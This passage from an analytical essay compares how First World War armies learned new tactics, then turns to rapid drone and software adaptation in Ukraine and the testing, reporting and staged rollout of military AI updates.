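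The French learned earlier but less evenly. After terrible losses in August 1914 they developed careful artillery methods, and Philpott and Boff think the French had overtaken the Germans by late 1916. General Robert Nivelle then won back ground at Verdun with short, violent attacks, became commander in chief and announced, "We have the formula". He kept to his plan of attack for April 1917 even after learning that the Germans had captured it. The attack failed, which led to widespread mutinies. In May 1918, more than three years after Joffre's warning, General Duchesne ignored an order to position his army in depth, and the Germans advanced 12 miles in a day.

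### Why some armies changed faster

Tim Travers, in *The Killing Ground* (1987), blamed British failures on a closed command culture in which officers depended on their superiors' favor and avoided telling them bad news. If he is right, good ideas should have stayed in the lower ranks until the leaders changed. Paddy Griffith, in *Battle Tactics of the Western Front* (1994), found much steadier improvement in British tactics. Aimée Fox, in *Learning to Fight*, traced how lessons traveled through informal contacts as well as official channels. *The British Army and the First World War* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) calls the process Fox describes "messy", with failures as well as successes. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, a key reason the army could adapt was that it had no rigid doctrine before 1914. If this second view is right, methods should have improved in many places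 at once, even under the same leaders.

Sir Douglas Haig commanded the British army in France from December 1915 until the end of the war, and its tactics changed greatly under him. This supports Griffith and Fox over a strong version of Travers's argument. But the blockage Travers described is easy to find in the German and French armies. Falkenhayn held up the new German defense until he lost his post. A British liaison officer noticed that the French high command under Nivelle favored the most optimistic predictions.

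Michael Hunzeker explains the differences in how armies learned by how they were organized. In an interview with Filipoff about his book *Dying to Learn*, he said armies should learn fastest if they delegate a moderate amount of authority in battle, control training centrally, and have trained analysts who can give senior commanders unwelcome conclusions. He says the British did not fully centralize training until mid-1918 and the French never really did. This explanation accounts well for Duchesne, and for British divisions that used different methods in the same year. It accounts less well for the British improvement in 1917, which came before training was fully centralized.

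Hunzeker's judgment of who learned fastest also depends on which way of fighting counts as best. New Books Network's *Dying to Learn* summarizes his view that only the Germans fully developed the doctrines that "in hindsight represented the best way to fight". But by August 1918 the Allied combination of tanks, aircraft and short bombardments was at least as effective. Philpott and Boff conclude that Germany had lost the race to innovate by then, partly because its staff often responded to failure by tightening control instead of questioning its assumptions. The Allies also had far more shells and tanks, so their success doesn't clearly show who learned better. Hunzeker's theory is most convincing about how quickly a method spreads once headquarters has chosen it. Whether headquarters chooses well depends more on honest reporting, which Travers thought was missing.

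### Better tactics, the same aim

The British, French and German armies changed how they attacked long before they questioned whether to attack. The Allies launched major offensives in 1915, 1916 and 1917. In 1917 the French suspended large attacks only when their soldiers mutinied, and the British continued their offensive in Flanders until November. After the German offensive of March 1918 stalled, Ludendorff kept attacking in other sectors until July, using up the divisions he needed for defense.

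Staffs' prewar preference for attack may have contributed to the repeated offensives, but governments also had their own reasons to attack. Germany held most of Belgium and part of northern France, which the Allies could not recover by staying on the defensive, and German leaders wanted to win before large numbers of Americans arrived. Better tactics also gave staffs a good argument for another attack when they could show their governments a real improvement since the last one. Staffs with software that improves a plan every week could make that argument more often.

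### Short cycles in Ukraine

Methods now change much faster. In June 2025 the British government said that drone technology in Ukraine was evolving every six weeks on average, but did not explain how it calculated this. Enemy countermeasures help drive the pace. Daniel Patt, a defense researcher, told Congress in 2024 that the success rate of Excalibur, an American guided shell, had fallen in Ukraine from 70 percent to 6 percent within six weeks as the Russians learned to jam it.

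If a version of some software works for c weeks before the enemy counters it, and the next version takes r weeks to arrive, the share of time in which it works is

c / (c + r)

If c is six weeks, a force that needs one week for an update has working software 86 percent of the time. A force that needs four weeks has working software 60 percent of the time, and one that needs six months has it about 19 percent of the time.

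Some changes also need new hardware. Both sides jam the radio links that control small drones, so both now steer some drones through a long, thin fiber-optic cable. Crews had to learn to fly these drones without snagging the cable. Russian units used them to attack Ukrainian supply routes in the Kursk region in early 2025, and Ukraine expanded its own production that year.

Ukrainian units often buy or modify their own drones and deal directly with manufacturers. This produces many ideas, but a good one may take a long time to reach another brigade. In 2024 Russia set up a drone center called Rubikon, which tests equipment, fights with its own crews and trains others, much as Rohr's battalion did. If Hunzeker's theory is right, the Ukrainian arrangement should be better at finding new methods and the Russian one at spreading them.

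### Updating AI in the field

Pulkowsky had to teach his method to thousands of people, whereas a programmer could now send the same calculation to every connected gun overnight. The other steps are harder to shorten. New software would not have corrected the entry for the school in Minab, because the analyst's note about it was in a separate system. Testing also takes time, and Directive 3000.09 requires the US military to retest the software of autonomous weapons after changes to make sure that safety features still work. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, set a goal to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to discover what a new model does worse than the old one.

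Automatic records help with honest reporting, but commanders may still decide which ones headquarters sees. In 2025 Ukrainian units could earn points by uploading videos of successful strikes and exchange the points for equipment. Video evidence makes it harder to claim false hits, but the points give units a strong reason to report hits and much less reason to report misses. Engineers need to study the drones that missed if they are to fix the software.

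Users have to relearn a system when it changes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that an update could make an AI system more accurate but make the people who worked with it perform worse, because they had learned when to distrust the old version and the new one made different mistakes. An officer who knows that his software confuses tractors with rocket launchers can check for that mistake, but after an update the software may make others that he doesn't know to check for.

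A bad update can do far more damage than a badly taught drill. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Ukraine's army had a similar problem with a shared service on 24 July 2025, when a software failure at SpaceX shut down its Starlink satellite network for about two and a half hours. The head of Ukraine's drone forces reported that Starlink was down along the entire front. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine limited Starlink there to approved terminals, which cut off Russian units using smuggled ones. The change also caused trouble for some Ukrainian units that had not registered their privately bought terminals in time.

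The usual precaution is to try an update on a few units first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an update would save a force 100 drones a day but has a 10 percent chance of a fault that would lead to the loss of 2,000 drones in the day before anyone withdrew it. Releasing it to everyone at once has an expected loss of 200 drones. If 5 percent of the units try it for a day first, the expected loss is about 96, with 10 from the possible fault and the rest because the other units wait for the update. A three-day trial would raise the expected loss above 260, so immediate release would be better. The trial also has to include units that face the heaviest jamming and the worst weather, or the fault may not appear until the whole force has the update.
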